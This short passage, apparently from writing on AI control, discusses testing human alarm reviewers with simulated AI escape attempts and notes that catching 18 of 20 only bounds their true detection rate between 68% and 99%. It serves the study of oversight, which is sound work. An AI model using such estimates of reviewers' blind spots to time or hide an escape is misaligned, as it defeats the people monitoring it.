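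Testing the people who check alarms with simulated escapes, as suggested earlier, also gives only a rough measure of their detection rate. A team that catches 18 of 20 could plausibly have a true rate from 68% to 99%.
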